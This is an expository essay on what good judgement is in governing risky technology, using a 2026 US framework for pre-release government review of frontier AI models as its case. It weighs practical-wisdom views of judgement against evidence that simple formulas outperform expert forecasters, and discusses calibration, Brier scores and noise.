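# Good Judgement in Governing Technology, and Whether Decision Aids Build or Replace It

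## What judgement is and why governing technology calls for it

Judgement is the ability to reach a reasoned view of what is true, what matters and what to do when no rule or calculation settles the answer. People who govern risky technologies need it because they often have to act before they have all the evidence. They also increasingly rely on decision aids, which are tools that inform, recommend or carry out part of a decision, such as risk scores and AI assistants. Psychologists, philosophers and public administration scholars have debated for decades what good judgement is and whether such tools build it in their users or replace it.

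### A new model under review

The United States government has been making decisions of this kind since June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which AI developers can give the government early access to a "covered frontier model". A model is covered if its cyber capabilities pass a threshold, which the Director of the National Security Agency determines with the help of classified tests. Officials then have access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other "trusted partners". These are outside organisations that get the model before everyone else, and the public launch may come later still.

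Somebody in that window has to decide whether to object. The order contains no procedure for objecting, and one clause rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. Yet officials had already intervened twice before the framework was finished. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from the developer Anthropic, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group at the government's request, and by 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing in practice. But it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The newsletter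 Transformer was harsher in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, calling the 12 June decision arbitrary because it was based on no formal test or agreed threshold, and apparently only on a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards.

That complaint is partly fair, but in June the officials had no agreed threshold to apply, and they still had to decide whether to act or leave the models alone.

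### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A decision is under risk when the person deciding knows the probability of each outcome, and under uncertainty when the probabilities are unknown or do not exist. An insurer with a million house policies faces risk, because the number of houses that burn each year hardly changes, even though nobody knows which ones will. An official asking whether criminals will use a new AI model to shut down a hospital faces uncertainty, because nobody has released that model before and there is no record of how it has been used.

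Often people cannot even list the possible outcomes. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, uses "great uncertainty" to describe decisions in which people do not know the possible outcomes, their options or where the problem begins and ends. The more common term is "deep uncertainty", in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the right model of the situation or the value of the outcomes.

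Nordström takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson a list of the kinds of uncertainty that can occur together in one decision, and all of them occur in the review of a new model. Whether the model can break into a well-defended network today is a factual question that tests can largely settle. It is harder to know what people will find it can do once millions of them try, because that uncertainty is about what is possible at all. How hackers and rival developers will respond is uncertain because it depends on other people's choices. There is also uncertainty about values (how much delay is a given gain in safety worth?), about the structure of the decision (is it about this model, or about every model of similar power?) and about words, since "frontier" means whatever systems are most advanced that year.

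Nordström concludes that officials cannot expect time or new information to remove great uncertainty about AI policy. That seems right for the choice as a whole, but it is too pessimistic about the factual uncertainty, which 30 days of testing can reduce. She herself rejects the idea that all technology is unpredictable. Engineers improved the combustion engine in small, foreseeable steps, while hardly anyone foresaw what the internet would do to society. A later section describes methods for choosing under deep uncertainty, but someone still has to decide whether a case calls for them.

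### The price of waiting

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard argument against waiting to govern a technology until its effects are clear. A young technology is easy to steer, but nobody knows its effects well enough to say in which direction. By the time the effects are plain, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and steering it has become slow and expensive. His advice for handling this problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, was to prefer decisions that are cheap to correct later.

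Pre-release review is an attempt to act early, before a model has customers who would be affected. The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable came later, and Transformer complained that it disrupted customers everywhere. The withdrawal was possible only because the developer still controlled access. Once a developer has let people download a model and run it themselves, no government can recall it. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 falls between these cases. It let a few users find out what the model did while the company could still change course. The dilemma is therefore less strict than it first sounds, because a regulator can sometimes learn more about a model without giving up much control.

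Regulators do not often manage this, if the people involved are right about their own work. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people with roles in AI or biotechnology policy, including civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. The interviewees mostly expressed doubt. A UN policy lead on health security said in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Several described governance as reactive and said it would take a disaster to bring about better systems. These are the opinions of 16 people, recruited largely through the researchers' contacts, so they cannot be generalised to the whole profession. The American order only partly fits the pattern. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of what Mythos could do to computer systems, so officials were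 reacting to a capability rather than a catastrophe.

### Vickers's three judgements

Sir Geoffrey Vickers (1894–1982), a British lawyer and administrator, spent much of his later life studying what officials do when they make policy. In a 1978 filmed interview hosted by The Open University, he said that technology had given people enormous power to change things but very limited power to change them predictably. *The art of judgment*, first published in 1965, treats policy making as a mental skill in one half and as an institutional process in the other. Vickers split the skill into three kinds of judgement, which Orbus Software summarises in a guide for people who design organisations' computer systems. Reality judgement concerns what is the case, value judgement concerns what ought to be, and instrumental judgement concerns the best means available.

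In the review of a new model, the reality judgement covers what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold and how soon a rival will offer the same capabilities without the safeguards. A jailbreak report is weak evidence for this judgement until reviewers know how much skill the jailbreak takes and what it unlocks.

The value judgement is about what to protect and who should lose out as a result. The same model can help an attacker find a flaw in a hospital's software or help the hospital find it first. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new avenue of attack. The order does not specify which concern an official should put first when they conflict.

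The instrumental judgement is the choice of what to do: let the release go ahead, ask for a smaller one, give defenders time to repair their software, or use export controls. Means have side effects. Export law could stop Anthropic's models quickly, but critics thought this misused a power meant for something else, and it left other developers unsure what "voluntary" meant.

*Vickers' The Art of Judgement* (1995), a reassessment of the book in the journal *Political Studies*, found it worth rereading but warned that the exercise would probably be nostalgic. The division still has at least one use, which is to expose value judgements that look like technical findings. The classified tests measure a model's cyber capabilities, but setting the threshold takes a value judgement, because a low threshold delays useful models, a high one lets dangerous models through, and no test can determine which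 mistake is worse. Nathan and Hyams cite earlier interview studies in which science policy makers escaped responsibility for choices about values by turning them into technical ones.

### Likierman's six elements

Vickers analysed the parts of a decision, while Sir Andrew Likierman, a former dean of London Business School, focuses on the person making it. He defines judgement as combining personal qualities with relevant knowledge and experience to make a decision or form an opinion. According to London Business School's *Improving judgement in six steps*, he interviewed more than 800 people in over 20 countries and identified six elements of judgement, each with a question to ask oneself.

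| Element | The question, in short | In the review of a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and experience | Is what I know relevant here? | Experience with ordinary software may not carry over |
| Awareness | Am I reading the situation correctly? | Noticing what a developer's briefing leaves out |
| Trust | Can I rely on these people and this information? | The developer knows most about the model and has most to gain from its release |
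| Feelings and beliefs | Which biases and emotions are at work in me? | The government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic |
| Choice | Am I choosing in a way likely to give the best outcome? | A staged release, besides yes and no |
| Delivery | Can anyone carry this out? | Whether the law lets the government hold a model back |

Knowledge, awareness and trust mostly serve what Vickers called reality judgement, while choice and delivery are largely instrumental. The place of values is less settled. An earlier version of the list, in CFMA's *the elements of good judgment*, included "detachment", which meant removing emotions and biases from the decision. Likierman (2025), in *Ideas Into Action*, a set of checklists from his book, still advises managing one's biases, but also being clear about one's values so that they form part of the judgement. That is an improvement, since an official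 with no values could not choose between faster innovation and safer hospitals. The change is also a reminder that the six elements are one man's way of sorting a large number of interviews. Because interviews record what experienced people believe judgement involves, they cannot establish that working through the list makes anyone better at it.

Some of the advice in the checklists is concrete. Likierman suggests that people under pressure to choose find out whether the deadline is artificial, such as a 30-day limit that someone picked arbitrarily. He also tells readers to insist on knowing what words such as "possible" and "likely" mean. A reviewer who calls serious misuse "unlikely" may mean one chance in three or one in a hundred, so nobody can check the forecast afterwards.

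### Keeping score

Forecasts stated as numbers can be checked against results. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and what happens. If a person is well calibrated, about 70% of the things they call 70% likely will happen. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, summarises a record of forecasts in one number. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the forecasts, where *p* is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

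A forecast of 90% gets a penalty of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it is right and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is wrong. An expert who always says 90% and is right 60% of the time therefore has an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% gets 0.25, so the expert does worse despite being right more often than not. The expert would have to be right 70% of the time to match 0.25. Overconfidence of this sort is common among officials, as a later section shows.

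Had the expert said 60% throughout, the score would have been 0.24. In general, if a person says *p* about events that happen with frequency *q*, the average score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is the penalty for bad calibration, which was 0.09 for the expert and vanishes when stated confidence matches the facts. The rule therefore rewards people for stating their true confidence. But an honest forecaster can still score poorly, since 0.24 is barely better than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. If 60 of 100 questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who says 60% every time scores 0.24. A second forecaster says 90% on 50 of the questions, of which 45 turn out "yes", and 30% on the rest, of which 15 do. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores 0.15 because she can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

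The Brier score suits only part of the official's task. It can be used to grade a forecast of whether someone will use a model in a successful attack on a hospital within six months, because the outcome will become known. Whether to delay the model's release also depends on values, so there is no outcome against which to score the answer. If officials hold a model back, nobody learns what its release would have done. The score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If one reviewer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%, their estimates differ by a factor of 100, but their scores differ by only about 0.0001 if no catastrophe follows.

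Scoring also needs a record that others can see. CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the administration had finalised its AI testing framework in August without publishing it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions* on Lawfare, noted that outsiders could not even tell which models it covers. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that by November the administration had declined to hand over key documents, despite an earlier agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. The same month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, raising concern about the centre's independence. The officials may be judging well, but outsiders have little means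 of finding out, and the officials lose criticism that might correct them.

### What an aid does to its user

Reviewers can use several kinds of decision aid when they assess a new AI model. The simplest is a score, such as the model's result on a cyber test. Other tools recommend a course of action, such as delaying a release. Automated tools do part of the work, for instance by scanning software for flaws. Analytic models let people explore consequences, such as how fast an attack might spread if half of all hospitals had repaired their systems. Conversational AI can do a little of each. A reviewer can ask it to summarise a developer's safety report, argue against release, and then draft the decision.

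Each of these can inform a judgement or replace it. Likierman told Gulf Business, in *LBS' Sir Andrew Likierman on making better choices*, that a decision may rest on a computer-generated formula or on instinct, with no need for judgement. In that sense, an official who signs whatever the tool proposes has made a decision without judgement, though it may be a good one.

A decision aid's effect on an official should be measured both by her aided performance, which is how well she decides while using it, and by her unaided skill, which is how well she decides when it is absent or wrong. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer finds 70 of every 100 serious flaws in models' safeguards when working alone, and 90 with an AI tool. Two years later she still finds 90 with the tool, but only 55 without it. Her unaided skill has fallen by 15 points, but a manager who sees only her results with the tool would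 see a 20-point improvement over where she began.

The manager may be right. If the tool is unavailable in one case out of 20, the reviewer still finds about 88 flaws in 100 overall, far more than she found alone. But relying on the tool becomes a bad choice if it fails in the cases where a mistake does the most harm. That is a concern in this field because a tool built on experience with old models is most likely to fail on a model that does something new. A wrong answer from the tool can also be worse than no answer, since the reviewer may follow it.

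An aid cultivates judgement if using it makes people more skilled at working without it. It substitutes for judgement if it does the work in the person's place, whether or not results improve. Deskilling is a fall in unaided skill caused by using an aid. The term also covers recruits who used the aid from their first day and never acquired the skill.

How worrying this is depends on what judgement is, and there are four main views. Some people think judgement is practical wisdom, a feel for particular cases that comes with experience and character and that nobody can write down as rules. Others think people judge so inconsistently that formulas should replace them, or at least constrain them. A third group thinks judgement is a skill that people can improve, like any other, through practice and honest feedback on their record. A fourth group warns that people who rely on decision aids use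 their judgement less, and that it weakens over time as a result.

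## The view that judgement is practical wisdom and cannot be turned into rules

The oldest of the four views goes back to Aristotle, in the fourth century BC. He called the ability to decide well *phronesis*, translated as practical wisdom or prudence. A person with phronesis sees what a particular situation calls for and does it. People who hold this view today accept that rules and calculations are useful, but deny that any set of rules could let someone without practical wisdom decide as well as someone who has it.

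### Knowledge of particulars

Aristotle explains the idea in *The Nicomachean Ethics* with an example about diet. One man knows that white meat is healthy and easy to digest, but does not know which meats are white. Another knows only that chicken is healthy. The second man is more likely to make somebody well, because people act on particular things and he can pick out a healthy one. Aristotle thought it best to have both kinds of knowledge, but he preferred the practical kind if he had to choose.

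In *Book 6* of the same work, Aristotle observes that young people can become good mathematicians but are not expected to be prudent. A clever child can grasp abstractions, but prudence requires familiarity with many particular cases, which takes years to acquire. Prudence also requires good habits. Aristotle thought that these teach a person which ends are worth pursuing, and that experience then helps her to reach them in the case at hand. He would have expected one well-brought-up person to make what Vickers called value judgements and reality judgements together.

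This is a problem for new technology, because nobody has long experience of an AI model that does something new. An Aristotelian could answer that a reviewer's most useful experience is of developers, hackers and government departments, which change more slowly than models do. That answer is fair when the question is how people will behave once a model is released, but much weaker when the question is what the model can do.

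### Kant's regress

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that applying rules always requires judgement. In *The Analytic of Principles*, part of his *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant (1781) defines judgement as the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. Instructions for doing that would be another rule, and applying it would take judgement again. The same would be true of any further rule, so eventually a person has to apply a rule without having a rule for how to apply it.

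If the American government adopted a rule to delay any model that gives attackers serious help, a reviewer reading a jailbreak report would have to decide whether the help is serious. Officials could add that help is serious if it lets a novice do what used to take an expert. The reviewer would then have to decide whether a student with two years of programming experience is a novice, and defining "novice" would only raise new borderline cases.

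Kant concluded that judgement is "a peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught". A physician, a judge or a ruler may know the rules of his field well enough to teach them and still stumble when he applies them, because he lacks the natural talent or has had too little practice with examples. Kant called examples the "go-cart of judgment", after the wheeled frame in which toddlers learned to walk. He thought people without much talent could never do without examples, but warned that examples also encourage people to use rules as formulas without understanding the principle.

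The regress argument is sound, but it proves only that every rule leaves some judgement to the person who applies it. How much depends on the rule. If the rule is to delay any model that scores above 80 on a certain test, the reviewer does little more than read a number. The difficult judgement came earlier, when somebody chose the test and the threshold. The argument also does not show that people use their remaining discretion well. A regulator could therefore accept Kant's argument and still want rules that are as precise as possible.

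### Berlin on political judgement

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, made a similar argument about politics in a BBC radio talk, *Political Judgement* (1957). He argued against the hope that a science of society would one day guide statesmen as mechanics guides engineers. In a later printed version, Berlin (1996) imagines a statesman in a crisis who asks a team of political scientists to collect similar cases from history and work out what they have in common. The team would find few cases, and what they shared would be too thin and general to help. The details discarded as peculiar to each case might be the ones that mattered. Hörcher (2026), in *Isaiah Berlin on prudence, practical judgement and the sense of history*, connects this with Berlin's belief that politics has no general laws like those of nature, because people are free and communities have different political cultures.

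Berlin thought that successful statesmen can take in a mass of shifting, overlapping facts and see how they fit together and what is likely to follow. He compared this ability to the way trainers know their animals and conductors know their orchestras. He insisted that it was "perfectly ordinary, empirical" and involved no magic. It also has to work fast. A driver in a hurry who comes to a rickety bridge cannot stop to survey it, so any engineering she knows will help her only if it has already become almost instinctive.

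Unlike Aristotle, Berlin thinks a person can have good political judgement without being virtuous. His favourite example is Bismarck, whom he calls far from admirable, and he says that successful statesmen have the gift "whether they are wicked or virtuous". He counts the Austrian emperor Joseph II as inept, though Joseph was a better man than his more successful rivals. Aristotle would have called a man with Bismarck's gift and bad aims clever but not wise. The difference matters to anyone choosing officials, because a reviewer with the gift Berlin describes might understand developers and ministers very well and use what she saw to advance her own career.

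Berlin argued against relying on scientific models in politics, but he thought it "sheer obscurantism" to deny that they could help. He repeats a story about the British prime minister Lord Salisbury, who was supposedly asked on what principle he decided whether to go to war. Salisbury replied that when he had to decide whether to take an umbrella, he looked at the sky. Berlin comments that if a reliable science of political weather forecasting existed, people would condemn this method as too subjective. He believed such a science was still very far off, though perhaps not impossible. His argument therefore loses force wherever people can forecast political events reliably.

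### Arendt on the problem-solvers

The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought she had seen what happens when officials act as though that science already existed. In *Lying in Politics*, published in The New York Review of Books in November 1971, she discussed the Pentagon Papers, a secret 47-volume study of American decisions about Vietnam that had leaked to the press that year. She criticised, among others, the "problem-solvers", men the government had recruited from universities and think tanks, some of them equipped with game theory and systems analysis. She wrote that they "did not judge, they calculated". One memo from 1965 divided America's aims in the war into 70% avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20% keeping South Vietnam out of Chinese hands and 10% giving its people a better life.

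Other documents put odds on the outcomes of military action. Arendt objected that even odds of 80 to 20 against a general war would not show that a government could take the chance, because the risk was both enormous and incalculable. These are separate objections. A calculation can account for the size of a risk. If success is worth 10 and war would do 100 units of harm, the expected result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the gamble is not worth taking. Officials who looked only at the odds were calculating badly. Incalculability is the more serious objection. If nobody knows whether the harm would be 100 or 100,000, or if somebody made up the 20%, the result is meaningless. Decisions under deep uncertainty often have this problem.

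In Arendt's own account, some of the analysis was good, and people who relied on experience did no better than the calculators. American intelligence agencies estimated in 1961 that 80 to 90% of some 17,000 Viet Cong were local recruits, which contradicted the official claim that outsiders were directing the revolt. The estimates were good, but policy makers disregarded them. Systems analysts in the Defense Department advised against bombing North Vietnam, while Walt Rostow, an adviser to President Johnson, supplied a theory in favour of it. The older cold warriors relied on history instead of formulas. They had learned from the 1938 Munich agreement with Hitler that concessions lead to war, and they saw a second Munich in every gesture of reconciliation. Arendt concluded that both groups were unable or unwilling to learn from reality. This criticism is broader than the line about calculating,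 because it applies equally to experienced people with a favourite precedent.

### Smith's distinction and Pamuk's objection

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, brought a similar contrast to AI in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* identifies the difference between "reckoning" and "judgment" as a main theme of the book. Reckoning means manipulating representations without any commitment to whether they represent the world accurately. Judgement is deliberate thought that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation. To judge, in Smith's sense, a system must be able to distinguish a thing from its representation and the actual from the merely possible, and it must care about the difference.

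A tool reckons when it rates a model's safeguards at 92 out of 100. A reviewer who exercises judgement treats the 92 as a claim that may be false, and checks it because people could get hurt if it is. Smith held that no approach to AI used or proposed at the time would produce genuine intelligence. High test scores cannot refute him, because his claim was about commitment rather than performance, but they also don't settle how much such commitment matters in practice.

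Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that Smith's standard is highly idealised. Smith admits that people often fail to meet it. If so, the human capacity for judgement is a weak reason for always keeping a human in charge. Pamuk asks how often people judge well, what happens when they do not, and whether a machine's mistakes would be worse. She suggests that the public might sometimes be better off with no human in the loop, even where a decision seems to require judgement. She also suspects that the standard changes over time. People in the eighteenth century admired feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius, but the same work came to seem mindless after machines took it over.

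Her objection affects what governments can ask of officials. Suppose a tired reviewer compares a score with a threshold, sees that it is lower and signs the form. The reviewer has met a rule requiring human approval, but by Smith's standard she was only reckoning. Governments cannot inspect her for existential commitment, but they can ask her to record what she examined besides the score and what finding would have changed her decision. Competent officials can do that on most days, and it would expose a signature given without thought. Smith's ideal remains useful for describing the danger that everyone involved passes on a number without caring whether it is true.

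Smith gives no test for telling which tasks need judgement. Pamuk draws a possible one from the work of the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, by which political decisions need judgement and reckoning is enough for purely technical ones. Setting the threshold in a model review would then count as political. But Coeckelbergh thinks AI issues are almost always political, so his test would leave little to reckoning. He also follows Arendt in holding that political judgement involves imagining how matters look to other people, which is rare among humans too.

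### Wood and Rebera on opaque systems

In July 2026, the philosophers Wood and Rebera used this tradition to advise people who use AI systems without being able to see how an input leads to an output. Most of the examples in their paper, *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, are military.

Wood and Rebera argue that nobody can fully predict an opaque system by examining it, and that no manual can cover every situation in which someone might use it. Experienced people, though, notice what matters in a situation even when they are not looking for it. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target, while a human sees that he is bathing and hesitates. Wood and Rebera hold that this sensitivity is uncodifiable, meaning that it cannot be reduced to rules, and that machines lack it. An operator can also apply it to the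 machine, learning the signs that it is near its limits much as a handler gets to know an animal. They conclude that responsible use depends above all on the user's character and training, with rules and technical explanations in support.

Wood and Rebera's default is to leave an opaque system switched off unless it clearly improves matters. They also treat judgement as a limited stock that tiredness and stress use up. In their view, a commander under a growing attack should hand tasks to an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgement for later decisions, and if neither her colleagues nor more predictable systems can take them on. They picture the stock as a meter that runs from 100 down to 0. Anyone who has delegated should finish the day close to 0, and if she has plenty left, she delegated too much. They offer this partly as protection against deskilling, but admit they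 have no sure remedy when the same skill is always delegated first.

Though vivid, the image of a meter is a poor guide for two reasons. A commander who finishes the day near 0 has little left for a surprise attack that night. She also has to read the meter herself, and she will read it least accurately when she is exhausted. Wood and Rebera partly answer the second problem, since they expect superiors to take decisions away from people whose judgement is failing.

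A larger problem is the claim that machines lack this ability. Wood and Rebera support it by remarking in parentheses that if these human capacities were codifiable, they "could – and likely would – be coded" into the system or into another one supervising it. This is doubtful even as a rough generalisation, because engineers leave many codifiable things uncoded when they lack the money, the data or the legal permission.

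More importantly, a machine may be able to acquire an ability that nobody can write down as rules. The inference to machines would work only if they had no abilities except those that people write into them. That is roughly true of software that engineers write line by line, but false of systems that learn from data. Nobody can state the rules by which they recognise a friend's face, yet engineers have trained systems to recognise faces from examples. Wood and Rebera explain earlier in the same paper that a learned system determines part of its own program, and that people may not know what it has learned.

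They could reply that a trained model is still code, since it consists of numbers and instructions for combining them. But "uncodifiable" would then mean that no possible program could respond to situations as a wise person does, and Aristotle, Kant and Berlin don't establish that. They were writing about rules and theories that people state and follow. Practical wisdom may well be uncodifiable in that narrower sense, but so is much of what a learned system does. Kant thought that practice with examples prepares a person to judge cases that rules don't settle, and training on examples does something similar for a machine. Smith's position is less exposed to this objection, because he accepted that machine learning succeeds by working below the level of human concepts and denied instead that the system cares about the result.

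Wood and Rebera also point out that developers cannot train a targeting system on every factor that might bear on a decision to kill, but no commander has met every factor either. Both have to extend what they have learned to new cases, and only tests can establish which does it better. The case for keeping a person in charge is stronger when it rests on responsibility, because a commander can answer for a death and, in Wood and Rebera's view, a machine cannot, however well it performs.

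### Good judgement and confident error

An experienced official's hunch is also opaque. She may not be able to explain how she reached it, and a bad hunch can feel as certain to her as a good one. If judgement cannot be reduced to rules, other people need some way to tell whether her hunch is good.

Aristotle's definition of practical wisdom does not help a minister choose between two confident advisers. Aristotle lists practical wisdom among the states in which the soul possesses truth, and leaves out opinion because opinion can be mistaken, so anyone who turns out to be wrong was not exercising practical wisdom. Aristotle also recommends giving the unproved opinions of experienced and prudent people as much respect as proofs, because experience has taught them to see correctly, but the minister would first have to know which adviser was prudent. In *Isaiah Berlin and the Aesthetics of Judgment*,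 the political theorist Steven Smith notices a circularity in explaining good judgement by good character, which is just as hard to pin down.

Berlin says that good judgement in any field means using the methods that have turned out to work best in it. But great decisions are rare, so a good record can come from luck. If 100 officials each made four momentous yes-or-no decisions in their careers by tossing a coin, about six would get all four right. Berlin also picked his examples with hindsight, and even then the verdict depends on when one looks. He includes Napoleon among the bold leaders who understood their material, although Napoleon lost his empire. He adds that people of good judgement seem to have good luck more often than others, which is what one would expect if some of them were only lucky.

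A better reply from defenders of practical wisdom is that judgement need not be private. A person who cannot state a rule can usually still point to the features of the case that moved her, and experienced colleagues can look at the same features and disagree. The cold warriors who kept likening new conflicts to Munich would have struggled to answer if someone had pressed them on how Vietnam differed. Wood and Rebera add that rules can act as a check. When a commander's intuition departs sharply from the official rule, she has a reason to look for something she missed. Her superiors can also watch her make many small decisions before they trust her with a large one. Anyone who would rather rely on a track record or a formula faces Kant's problem again, because they still have to decide whether the present case is enough like the past ones.

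This reply is convincing where people make small decisions often and discover mistakes quickly, as on a hospital ward. It is less convincing for the review of frontier models, where decisions are few and the reviewers may all have learned the same mistaken lesson. It also gives critics a way to test an official's judgement. Once she has named the features that influenced her decision, they can give each a weight and check whether the resulting formula does better than she does.

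## The view that formulas should replace or discipline judgement

Since the mid-twentieth century, psychologists have compared experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas that use the same kinds of facts. The formulas have usually done at least as well. Some researchers conclude that formulas should replace experts wherever possible. Others would let experts keep deciding, but by a procedure that makes them more consistent.

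### From Meehl to 136 studies

The American psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate in 1954 with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In what he called the clinical method, a professional considers the facts about a person and reaches a view, while the statistical method enters the facts into an equation or table that always treats them the same way. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the two on questions such as whether students would succeed or patients would become violent. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, note that the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet forecast better in almost every study. Meehl attributed this partly to clinicians' neglect of base rates, meaning how often an outcome occurs among similar people. A clinician who has heard a disturbing life story may confidently forecast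 violence even if only 5 in 100 such patients become violent.

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled the results of 136 studies in a meta-analysis comparing formulas with clinicians' judgement. Formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two roughly tied in 65. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate. They did especially well on questions as different as throat infections, job turnover and suicide attempts.

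These results show that formulas rarely do worse than human judgement, but not that they usually do better. Where the two perform equally well, a formula may still be cheaper, but a hospital could reasonably keep relying on its clinicians if patients want someone who can explain a decision. The review also covered only human health and behaviour, where similar cases recur, and included nothing like the decision whether to release a new AI model.

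### Why crude formulas work

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that formulas can often succeed with much cruder weights than those statisticians choose to fit past results as closely as possible. He compared several ways of predicting how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate psychology graduate students. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the professors' ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula with fitted weights for test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38. When Dawes put the three on a common scale and added them up, the correlation was 0.48.

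The committee's figure is based on only 23 students, so that gap alone might be luck. But Dawes found a similar pattern elsewhere. The table gives correlations between predictions and results, with the fitted weights tested on cases that were not used to choose them.

| Prediction | Human judges | Formula copying each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
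| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 students, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades of the same students, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' ratings in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Researchers made the formulas that copied judges by working out how much weight each judge seemed to give each fact, then applying those weights mechanically. In the study of psychiatric patients, 26 of the 29 copies did better than the clinicians they were based on. A copy gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, while a clinician's answer also depends on distractions and on the cases she has just seen. This consistency explains the copy's advantage, since it has no knowledge that the clinician lacks.

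Dawes and a colleague chose the size of each weight at random and fixed only its direction, so that higher grades always counted in a student's favour. These formulas did about as well as the copies, or better. The judges' expertise therefore lay mostly in knowing which facts mattered and in which direction, and Dawes's advice was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". In another study, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded its features and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did.

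A university vice-president told Dawes that he had merely used poor judges, and Dawes replied that nobody had produced better ones. Of the 29 clinicians, five were more accurate than a formula that weighted every factor equally, and none was more accurate than a formula with weights fitted to the data. In a study of bank lending, 43 loan officers correctly predicted whether firms would go bankrupt 74% of the time. Predictions based only on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities were correct 80% of the time.

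The philosophers Bishop and Trout go further than most, arguing that experts facing high-stakes decisions should sometimes hand their cases to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve". They add in parentheses that discovering the formula takes some expertise. This is a large concession when a technology is new and nobody yet knows which facts matter.

### Bias and noise

A formula's consistency matters because inconsistency is itself a source of error. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021), explains this with teams at a shooting range. A team is biased if its shots cluster to one side of the target, and noisy if they are widely scattered.

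Suppose five assessors estimate the chance that criminals will misuse a new AI model within a year, and the true chance is 20%. Their estimates are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%, so their errors are −10, 0, 10, 20 and 30 percentage points. The mean squared error is the average of the squares of these errors (100, 0, 100, 400 and 900), which is 300.

Bias is the average error. The average estimate is 30%, which is 10 points too high, so the squared bias is 100. Noise is the scatter of the estimates around their own average. They lie 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20 points away from 30%, and the squares of those distances average 200. In general,

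mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

which here is 300 = 100 + 200. Noise accounts for two-thirds of the error. If all five assessors used a formula that gave 30%, the error would fall to 100, although the formula would be no better informed than they were. Averaging their five estimates would do the same.

But a consistent formula can still be less accurate than inconsistent people. A formula that always gave 40% in this case would have no noise, but its bias of 20 points would give it a mean squared error of 400, which is worse than that of the five inconsistent people. Whether a particular formula beats people therefore has to be tested. On accuracy, the book claims only that "Models are consistently better than people, but not much better" (quoted in Hai-Jew, 2023, *Book review*). According to the book, much of the future depends on things nobody can know in advance, which limits formulas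 and people alike.

An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answer, by giving several people the same case and comparing their judgements. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak about an insurance company that tried this with its underwriters, who price policies. Executives expected variability of about 10%, but it was about 55%. A regulator could likewise give one developer's safety report to ten reviewers who work separately.

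The error equation, like the Brier score, does not apply to value judgements. A government still has a reason to decide once, for everyone, how much delay a gain in safety is worth, because otherwise a developer's treatment depends on which reviewer handles its case.

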